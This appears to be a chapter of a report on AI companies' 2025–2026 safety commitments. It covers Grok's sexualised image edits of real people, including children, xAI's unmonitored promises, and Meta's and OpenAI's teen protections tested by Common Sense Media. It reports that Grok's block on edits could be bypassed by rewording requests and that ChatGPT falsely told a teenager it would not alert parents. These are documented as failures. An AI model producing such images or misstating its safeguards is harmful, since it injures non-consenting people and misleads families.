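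On 18 November, a day after the system card, OpenAI described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. The launch review that OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to reform was now one of several checks, and the newer ones dealt mainly with agents that exceed their authority rather than chatbots that flatter users.

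## 2026: Grok's sexualised images and what remained of xAI's promises

xAI faced a new scandal over Grok's image editing, which its 2025 promises hardly covered. From December 2024, premium subscribers to X could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit a picture and get the result as a public reply. X opened image generation to all its users a year later. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) cites court filings in a proposed class action against xAI, in which the plaintiffs say users quickly began giving Grok instructions such as "Remove her clothes."

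A plaintiff from South Carolina posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January 2026. The next day she found that Grok had made an image from it and posted the result publicly. A plaintiff from Ohio counted at least six altered versions of a photo within two days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that users also had Grok undress children in photos and put them in sexualised positions.

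In the failures of 2025, chatbots mostly harmed their users or offended people who read their posts. Grok's sexualised images harmed people who had not asked it for anything, and warnings or parental controls on their own accounts would not have helped them.

### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had tested ChatGPT with simulated teenagers in 2025. On 22 January it estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) gave the period as less than two weeks, which implies more than 8,900 images an hour. That rate is consistent with other researchers' finding of "thousands" an hour, which Nolan (2026) reported on 9 January.

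Other counts are lower, but they measure different things. The plaintiffs' lawyers refer to hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images. A group of US attorneys general wrote that users had Grok undress or sexualise people in tens of thousands of ordinary pictures. The attorneys general counted the original photos, each of which can yield several images, and "sexualised" is a broader category than "explicit".

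CCDH also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children, about one in 130 of the sexualised images in CCDH's total. Vergnolle cites this as a minimum and does not explain how the group drew its sample, but the true number could also be lower. This estimate is less certain than the total because such images were a small share of it. If researchers checked 1,000 sexualised images chosen at random, about 8 would show children at CCDH's rate. Chance could easily make that 4 or 13, which would scale up to 12,000 or 39,000. A larger sample would narrow the range, but reviewers would still have to judge a person's age from a picture. Even the low end of this hypothetical range would mean Grok had made such an image about every two minutes for nearly two weeks.

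### The limits on Grok and how they held

X and xAI first restricted who could use the feature, then what it could do and where.

| Date | Limit | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers could generate or edit images with Grok on X | Subscribers could carry on, and the separate Grok app stayed free |
| 14 January | The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else | Requests that the block failed to recognise |
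| 14 January | X blocked some image generation by country | Users elsewhere, whose images could still show people in the blocked countries |

The subscription limit probably reduced the number of images, since most X users do not pay, and it made those who continued easier to identify. But it did not make the remaining images less harmful. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate images in the standalone Grok app without subscribing, so anyone refused on X could use the app instead.

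The block on edits addressed the harm more directly. X's safety team said it had "implemented technological measures" that applied to all users, DW reported. These could be a filter, new training or an instruction in a prompt, which fail in different ways. The statement referred to the Grok account on X, so it was unclear whether the measures also covered the standalone app.

On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that Grok could still make the edits X had just said it would refuse. A slow rollout might explain those reports, but not the ones cited by TechSpot (2026) that the restriction was simple to bypass. Such a block has to detect that a picture shows a real person and that the requested clothing is revealing, and users can keep rewording a request until one version gets through.

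The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a more serious finding from Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. Even a system that refuses only when it suspects a lack of consent should refuse when the user admits it. The newspaper reported the finding in October but did not date the tests, so they show that the January measures failed at some point, but not how Grok behaved in the autumn.

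The attorneys general were more favourable but cautious. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, the D.C. Attorney General's Office reported that xAI's "limited measures" appeared to have reduced the volume of such images. The group asked for assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced". Both findings can be true, because a filter that stops most casual requests will sharply reduce the total but do little against determined users.

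Much less is known about how well the country-based block worked. It depended on the location of the person making the image, so a user in a country without the block could still edit a photo of someone in Britain and post the result on X, where the victim's friends and colleagues could see it.

### Why the 2025 measures did not reach the image tool

After the "white genocide" posts of May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review every change to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The first two measures deal with text instructions, but an image tool's output depends mainly on the image model's training, the filters on requests and results, and the settings that control who may use it.

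The published files helped little here, since the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 list included no separate prompt for image generation.

Prompt review is also meant to stop employees acting without permission, but in December 2025 xAI itself chose to offer image generation to everyone on X. A useful check would have been a test before release, in which staff tried to make sexualised images of real people and the company held the feature back if they succeeded. xAI had not promised any such test. OpenAI had at least written a rule in May 2025 that allowed behaviour problems to block a launch.

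In July 2025, xAI promised a filter for hate speech only. The filter could have caught Grok's sexualised images if xAI had extended it to cover them.

Vergnolle argues that the company chose to remove guardrails or not to build them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites a complaint alleging that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails", and accusations that it trained its model on child sexual abuse material. The company's willingness to sell sexual content is better documented than these allegations, since it had advertised a "spicy mode" for its image and video generator. A developer that allows some sexual images needs a more precise filter than one that refuses them all, because the filter has to separate invented adults from real people and from children.

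### The round-the-clock monitors

Of the three promises of May 2025, only monitoring could have caught this failure, because it covered what Grok posted and not just its instructions. The images were easy to find because Grok posted them publicly from its own account.

There is no public sign that the monitoring team played a part. The court filings describe altered images from the first days of January, and victims reported them to X, but the company did not restrict the tool until 8 January. In July 2025, by contrast, xAI froze Grok's account within about a day of the first antisemitic posts. Monitors may have raised the alarm in January without the public learning of it, but if so, managers took days to act on a warning about images of children.

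Staffing is another possible explanation. Grok's safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle, who cites The Washington Post. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so a team of two or three working those hours could not have done it. xAI may have used other employees or contractors as monitors, but it has not published their number, their working hours or the incidents they caught.

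### What the investigations changed

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, two days before X announced its block on edits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another the same week. The timing suggests that official pressure helped bring about the stronger limits, although X was also facing worldwide criticism. Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open.

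On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, so it could investigate the platform but not the company that made the model. Ofcom explained that the relevant duties cover AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or find it in search results. They don't cover an image that someone makes privately and keeps. One of the California plaintiffs alleges that her father used Grok in this way to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and the images never appeared on X. In Britain, a separate law made it illegal from 6 February to create sexualised images of people without their consent or to ask for them, but it applies to the person making the request.

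Ofcom also planned its own "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that the regulator controlled. Such an audit provides stronger evidence than a company's assurance because the testers see what an ordinary user would see.

By 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reported only one change to X's systems. Ofcom had found that, under certain conditions, accounts without age verification could open pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X fixed the fault at once, but Ofcom noted that it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The News International mentioned that Ofcom had also disclosed new restrictions on Grok, but did not describe them.

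Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal material. It had made no finding against X. If it decides that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's investigation could not cover xAI, Grok's developer, but Britain's data protection regulator was separately investigating both companies, including whether Grok had suitable safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

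The European Commission had started asking about Grok before the image scandal. It sent X questions on 19 September 2025, some of them about that summer's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. That December it fined X €120 million for other matters, such as deceptive design and a lack of openness about advertising. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal case on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

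Vergnolle's reading of X's risk reports suggests that X had not assessed the risks of Grok, although the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for such risks themselves. X had filed three annual reports. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X could reply that Grok is a separate product, but that is hard to maintain when the Grok account answers inside X's own threads. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

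On 16 January, California Attorney General Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). X had already announced its main limits. A month later, Bonta's office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. No outcome appears to have been made public by early December.

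The clearest legal change is in the EU's AI Act, which from 2 December 2026 prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. This makes protections like those X added in January a legal duty that developers cannot quietly drop. Enforcement will be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

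### The 2025 promises by late 2026

| xAI's promise | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts and take feedback on every change (May 2025) | The files are still public, but the last dated change is from 18 November 2025 |
| Prevent employees from changing a prompt without review (May 2025) | Unknown. xAI never described the checks, and the public files no longer offer a way to look for unreviewed edits |
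| Monitor Grok's answers around the clock (May 2025) | No visible role in the image scandal |
| Block hate speech before Grok posts it (July 2025) | Unknown. xAI has published no figures on what the filter catches |

xAI last updated Grok's public prompts before X opened image generation to everyone, and about eight weeks before the block on edits. If xAI changed Grok's instructions for either step, the public files do not show it. In July 2025, by contrast, xAI published a corrected prompt for Grok 4 within days. Updated prompts could have shown whether part of the remedy was a written instruction, which is easier to get around than a filter, though they would not have explained the image failure.

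No outsider appears to have compared the files with Grok's live prompts since the updates stopped. The files are still useful for studying Grok's behaviour in 2025, but they are not a reliable guide to the instructions it follows in late 2026.

xAI does not appear to have explained the gap. Its change of ownership cannot have started it, because Musk merged the company into SpaceX only in February 2026, more than two months after the last update, and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. The new owner inherited a public promise that had already lapsed and did not revive it.

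In May 2026, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content in Britain, with agreed targets for how quickly it would review users' reports. X had to submit performance figures every quarter, and the first set showed that it had met the targets. Ofcom was still concerned about how well X handled such content, and meeting the speed targets did not show that its decisions were right. But the regulator had figures to check and a date for the next set. xAI's promises of 2025 included no figures or reporting dates, and when the prompt updates stopped, no one was in a position to demand that they resume.

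## 2026: how the protections for teenagers held up in use

Unlike xAI, Meta had set a date for its main promise of 2025, which was to give parents controls over their teenagers' chats with AI characters in early 2026. On 23 January it announced instead that teenagers would lose all access to the characters until it had built a new version. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* that the company disclosed this quietly, in an update to its October blog post. A trial in New Mexico was due to begin days later over claims that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation.

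### Meta's pause on AI characters

The pause was to begin within weeks and apply worldwide, in all of Meta's apps. According to Mosseri and Wang, it covers anyone who has given a teenager's birthday, and anyone who claims to be an adult but is flagged as a likely teenager by Meta's age prediction software. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, and the characters remained available to adults.

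Meta said the pause was for product development. It was building new characters "to give people an even better experience", and the promised parental controls would apply to those. It gave no release date but told TechCrunch that the version for teenagers would keep to topics such as sports and education. Whatever the motive, the pause protects more teenagers than the promised off switch would have, because it applies even if parents do nothing.

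Meta's pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters was still in force after the company launched a new tool for parents in April 2026. The tool's help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, says that under-18s can chat only with Meta AI and that Meta has removed the entry points to the characters. Meta's April and July posts on teenagers and AI did not mention a release of the new characters. The pause, which Meta had called temporary, therefore outlasted the "early next year" deadline for the parental controls it replaced, and left parents without the promised option of blocking individual characters.

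Meta's October 2025 plan left a gap in its protections around the assistant, and that gap remained in 2026. Over the year, Meta added ways for parents to monitor the assistant.

### Topics, alerts and the parents who receive them

In April, Meta began letting parents who supervise a teenager's account see a list of the topics their child had raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. The feature launched in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and Meta planned to extend it worldwide within weeks. The list includes topics on which the assistant refused to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

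These topics are broad. According to the help page, when a teenager asks about one sub-topic, the parent sees the main topic with every possible sub-topic attached. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so a question about a sprained ankle and one about despair can look the same. Fairplay, the children's advocacy group, objected that such tools make parents, rather than the platform, responsible for safety, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*.

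Alerts address the most dangerous conversations more directly. In February, Instagram announced that it would tell supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026). In July, Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its assistant. Software flags a chat, a person reviews it, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous. Meta said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that these alerts were launching in four countries and would be available worldwide by the end of the year. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seemed at imminent risk.

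The same post shows that Meta had moved further from its August 2025 rule that its chatbots must not talk with teenagers about self-harm at all. More than 75 clinicians had reviewed replies to hundreds of prompts, and Meta was using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and not end the conversation "too abruptly". That is probably better for someone in distress than a flat refusal, but it relies much more on the model handling the conversation well.

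On 5 October, Meta began extending supervision to its separate Meta AI app, which the April tools had not covered. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents can see the topics of conversations there, but not the conversations themselves, and can choose a stricter setting that makes the assistant decline more requests.

These measures reach only families that have set up supervision, and neither Meta nor OpenAI has published what share of teenagers that covers. Meta reported in April that the number of US teenagers enrolled had more than doubled in a year. OpenAI wrote in February of "encouraging engagement from families" with its own controls. Common Sense Media argued in August, drawing on experience with social media, that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

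### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI was preparing to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions for adults while Meta was removing a product for teenagers. In mid-October 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI launched parental controls, Altman wrote on X that the company would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for those who had verified their age. The plan to allow erotica was the most disputed part of his wider argument that OpenAI had made ChatGPT too restrictive out of caution over mental health.

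When critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, Sam Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, asked whether OpenAI could keep ChatGPT safe after the change.

The plan depended on age checks. In a brief that month, OpenAI promised adults secure ways to verify their age for adult features. Mistakes would have been more serious than before, because a 15-year-old who passed for an adult could have obtained sexual content from the chatbot as well as missing some protections.

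TechSpot reported that OpenAI aimed to release ChatGPT's erotica feature in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web reported that staff, investors and advisors had opposed it (*OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

Reports gave several reasons for OpenAI's decision to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode. Critics feared that it would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual material, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) added that age verification had shown unacceptable error rates and that advisers had warned of a "suicide coach".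 In TechSpot's account, OpenAI emphasized strategy more than safety, saying it was concentrating on other products. It had also given that reason for closing its video app Sora that week.

Investors also wanted OpenAI to retreat from its plans for an NSFW chatbot, so the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. The company did not renounce the idea either. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still limited erotic content.

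### ChatGPT for Teens and age prediction in use

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI grouped its protections for minors under a new name, ChatGPT for Teens. These settings, prompts and filters turn on when a user states an age of 13 to 17 or when the age prediction software classifies the user as under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced homework reminders, Study Hours when new chats open in a tutoring mode, and parental alerts about eating disorders. It also cited stricter rules in the Model Spec, which say ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers or imply that it has feelings.

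Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, objected that the new mode left ChatGPT's long-term memory unrestricted unless a parent restricted it. He called the lack of such default protections "a major gap in safety", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*. Memory was one of the features the Raine family blamed for their son's dependence on the chatbot.

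The most thorough outside test came from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October. The group had put about 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August, using accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. After the launch, it repeated those prompts on the same kinds of account and added new tests. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

To test age prediction, the researchers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like younger teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved an account into the teenage mode or asked for proof of age.

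OpenAI had promised in September 2025 to treat a user as a minor whenever it was unsure of their age. That rule seems to cover an account registered to a 19-year-old whose user repeatedly claims to be 13. But the test used only three accounts, and even a system that caught half of all such minors would miss all three one time in eight. The accounts were also new, and the software considers how long an account has existed and how its owner uses it, so a week may be too short. Still, a week is a long time for a 13-year-old who signs up with a false birthday to go without protection, and a reply that mentions their age could convince a parent that the protections are on.

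### The speed of alerts to parents

In the tests of late 2025, OpenAI's alerts took a day or more when they arrived at all. The company has since set a target of one hour. Common Sense Media tested this with more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, two of them with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures.

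OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it added this to its help page after seeing a draft of the findings. The testers had linked some accounts for less time than that and some for longer, and the group stood by its interpretation. The accounts linked for less time no longer count as evidence, since they could not have triggered an alert whatever the testers wrote. But the delay doesn't explain why the accounts linked for longer produced no alerts. It also meant that alerts didn't work in the first hours after parents set up the controls, which parents could not have known.

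The group received four alerts on accounts it had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the subject, a clear improvement on 2025 if typical. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was followed by another as the disclosures continued.

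The group concluded from this that alerts depend on an account's history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes. Four alerts are too few to establish that. Human reviewers may have judged the shorter conversations differently, or the linking delay may explain more of the missing alerts than the group believes. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many chats it flags and how quickly staff review them. Josh Golin of Fairplay had asked for much the same in August, when he told Engadget that he doubted the company had hired enough people to review chats thoroughly.

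For comparison, the group reported that some AI mental-health apps made for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. ChatGPT has far more users, so OpenAI would need many more reviewers to do the same. It is harder to excuse one reply to a 16-year-old's linked account, in which ChatGPT assured the user that it would not contact parents, although parental alerts were on.

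### What ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the group's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows what ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts contained on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Content of the reply | Before the August launch | After it |
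|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could be chance, but both figures are far below the 95% that the group requires. The share of replies that named a hotline fell more, from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. The share of ChatGPT's replies that asked a question, such as whether the user was safe at that moment, fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards.

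The teenage mode may not have caused all of this. The group acknowledged that it ran the two rounds one after the other, so any change in the underlying model would affect the comparison. OpenAI released new ChatGPT models in August and September, and its own tests showed that the August model for paying users had got worse on self-harm. The cause matters for the remedy, because changing the teenage mode's settings would not repair a weaker model.

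The clinicians who reviewed the replies also approved of much of what ChatGPT did. It refused to set a minimum calorie count for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, recognised signs of physical danger and urged her to tell her mother. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. OpenAI's safeguards against giving dangerous help held up better than its safeguards for bringing in outside help.

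The new rules on emotional dependence had little visible effect. When a user said friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in July and again, word for word, after the launch. In one conversation, a user on an account registered to a minor described four sleepless days and hearing voices, an apparent psychotic crisis. The app interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred, collecting the kind of feedback that had misled OpenAI in April 2025.

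OpenAI disputed the assessment and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The linking delay is the only specific flaw the company is known to have identified. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one, and that parents would not be able to tell.

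### Getting around the controls

Teenagers could bypass some of the controls in seconds. Study Hours places "@study" at the start of each message. A teenager can delete the prefix once per chat, and in the group's tests ChatGPT then completed every assignment. The tutoring mode also offered a "Show me the answer" button, which appeared in 43% of replies on the 13-year-old's account and 90% on the 17-year-old's. With the mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of 80 runs but did the homework in all of them, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch.

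Quiet Hours were stronger because they shut the app completely and left no prefix to delete, but a teenager could get around them by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could fix this by following the parent's schedule instead of the device's clock.

OpenAI had said that teenagers who spent a long time in ChatGPT would see break reminders more often, but the testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts. Each appeared in a single chat of more than 150 messages, and none appeared during three-hour sessions spread over several chats. OpenAI's October figure on how teenagers respond to reminders was encouraging, but these results suggest that many heavy users may never see one.

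No comparable test of Meta's 2026 measures appears to exist. Common Sense Media used teenage test accounts to examine Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in November 2025. Its assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found that all four failed to handle conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis reliably, though it credited the companies with improvements on explicit mentions of suicide. The assessment came before Meta's pause, alerts and clinicians' review, so it cannot show whether those changes worked. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors also used fake teenage accounts, to put high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

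### Removal, default limits and parental controls compared

The two companies relied on three designs, which differ in how much work it takes to check them and to get around them.

| Design | Example | What a tester needs | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Meta's AI characters | One teenage account and a few minutes | Register as an adult, or use another company's characters |
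| Default limits | ChatGPT's refusal of sexual roleplay; its crisis referrals | Hundreds of prompts, and experts to judge the replies | Register as an adult, or reword the request |
| Controls that depend on parents | Alerts, Quiet Hours, lists of topics | Linked accounts and days of waiting | Never link, unlink, open a second account or change the time zone |

Removing characters is the easiest protection to check, because a character is either available or not, whereas a crisis referral can be present, missing or badly worded. It is also the least selective, because it removes harmless characters along with harmful ones. Parental controls are the easiest to evade, and teenagers can get around most of them without technical skill. OpenAI's planned trusted-contact feature would not help teenagers without a linked parent, because it is for adults.

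Low enrolment can matter more than slow or missed alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 teenagers in crisis use a chatbot, 10% of them have a linked parent, and the system alerts the parent in 80% of those cases. Eighty families would receive an alert. Perfect detection would raise that to 100, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to 160. Default limits apply to every account that the company recognises as a teenager's, so flaws and repairs in them affect far more people.

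All three designs fail in the same way when a teenager registers as an adult. Meta's pause also covers users its software suspects are teenagers, but no outsider appears to have measured how many teenagers the software identifies. The only such test of OpenAI's software found that it identified none.

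## 2025 and 2026: laws, lawsuits and settlements that made promises binding

Meta and OpenAI could weaken or withdraw most of their protections for teenagers at any time, because parents had no clear legal right to what the companies had promised in their announcements. US authorities began to change that in autumn 2025.

### Letters, orders and conditions

On 25 August 2025, eleven days after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other AI companies. They warned, "You will be held accountable for your decisions," according to *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. They admitted that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had been too slow. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, demanded effective safeguards and said she and her colleagues would act if the companies did not provide them. The letter had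 no legal force, but Arizona was among the states that sued OpenAI almost 14 months later.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children, made money from engagement and enforced age limits. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not have to publish the answers, so the inquiry informed the regulator more than the public.

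The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage over OpenAI, which needed them not to oppose its plan to restructure. In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead on conditions, one of which confirmed that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed to keep reducing risks to teenagers. It had promised in May to block launches over bad behaviour, but only to the public. The attorneys general now had an agreement they could cite, although it did not specify how serious a failure had to be before the committee must act.

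In December, 42 attorneys general sent another letter about flattering and delusional chatbot responses. They asked for independent audits and for direct notice to users who had received harmful responses. Georgetown Law had asked OpenAI about such notice after the April update.

### What California's SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Meta's AI characters easily fit the definition. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant, but many people also use it for companionship, so OpenAI would struggle to claim the exemption.

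| Duty under SB 243 | What companies had already promised | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise | Some services already carried such notices | A duty on every operator |
| Keep a protocol for preventing suicidal content, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the protocol | OpenAI said it had trained its models to direct people to help since early 2023 | No protocol, no chatbot; the details must be public |
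| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | OpenAI had break reminders, at intervals of its choosing | A fixed maximum interval |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for known minors, and against telling them to engage in such conduct | Meta and OpenAI had promised to block sexual and romantic roleplay | Legal force, but for a narrower rule |
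| Report crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027 | Nothing comparable | Regular figures, which the state will publish |
| Face lawsuits from people whom a violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation | Nothing comparable | A right that users can enforce themselves |

The companies had promised more on sexual content than the law requires. SB 243 does not mention romance, so a chatbot that told a 14-year-old in writing that it loved them would not necessarily violate its clause on sexual content. Much of what Reuters found in Meta's standards might have been legal under that clause.

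The duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, which could give a company a reason not to find out. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT acknowledged a user's claim to be 13 but left the account in adult mode. In such a case, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI "knows" what a user has told its chatbot.

The reminder rule is similarly unclear. It applies to "continuing" interactions, and Common Sense Media's testers saw no reminder in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. If the time count restarts with each new chat, a teenager could use ChatGPT all day without seeing a reminder; otherwise, OpenAI may not be complying with the rule.

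The annual reports will contain the first figures on chatbot crises that companies are required to publish. But they will count referrals rather than people, and a higher number could mean more distress or a chatbot that detects distress more often. Suppose 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts and a chatbot refers 300 of them to a hotline. If an update raised that to 600, the reported figure would double even though no more users were in crisis. Readers will also need the companies' test scores to interpret the change.

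On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. Within months, Character.AI and Meta each imposed something close to that ban on their own characters, so the most restrictive measures of the period remained voluntary.

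### Other rules in force by December 2026

| Rule | In force since | Main duty or effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operators must detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and remind users of any age every three hours that they are talking to an AI. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | A developer cannot defend itself in court by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously |
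| Australia's online safety codes | 9 March 2026 | Services including companion chatbots must keep minors away from sexual and self-harm material |
| US Take It Down Act, on platforms' duties | 19 May 2026 | Platforms must remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU AI Act, on chatbots | 2 August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI |

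The EU's December ban on tools that make sexualised images without consent was in addition to these. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum standard for the quality of a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis, so the fall in OpenAI's self-harm scores in 2026 did not by itself break any of them.

State rules also came under federal threat in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation. In the same order, he asked his advisers to propose overriding such laws, except those on child safety. That exception gave SB 243 and similar laws some protection.

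### Character.AI from lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its characters. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed.

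Character.AI first tried milder measures, including a separate model for teenagers and reports to parents on how much time their children spent in the app. More families sued, including the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. On 29 October 2025, seven weeks after the FTC's order, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use characters to make stories and videos. Open-ended chat was the company's main product, so ending it for minors was a larger concession than adding a new setting, though minors made up only a small part of its audience.

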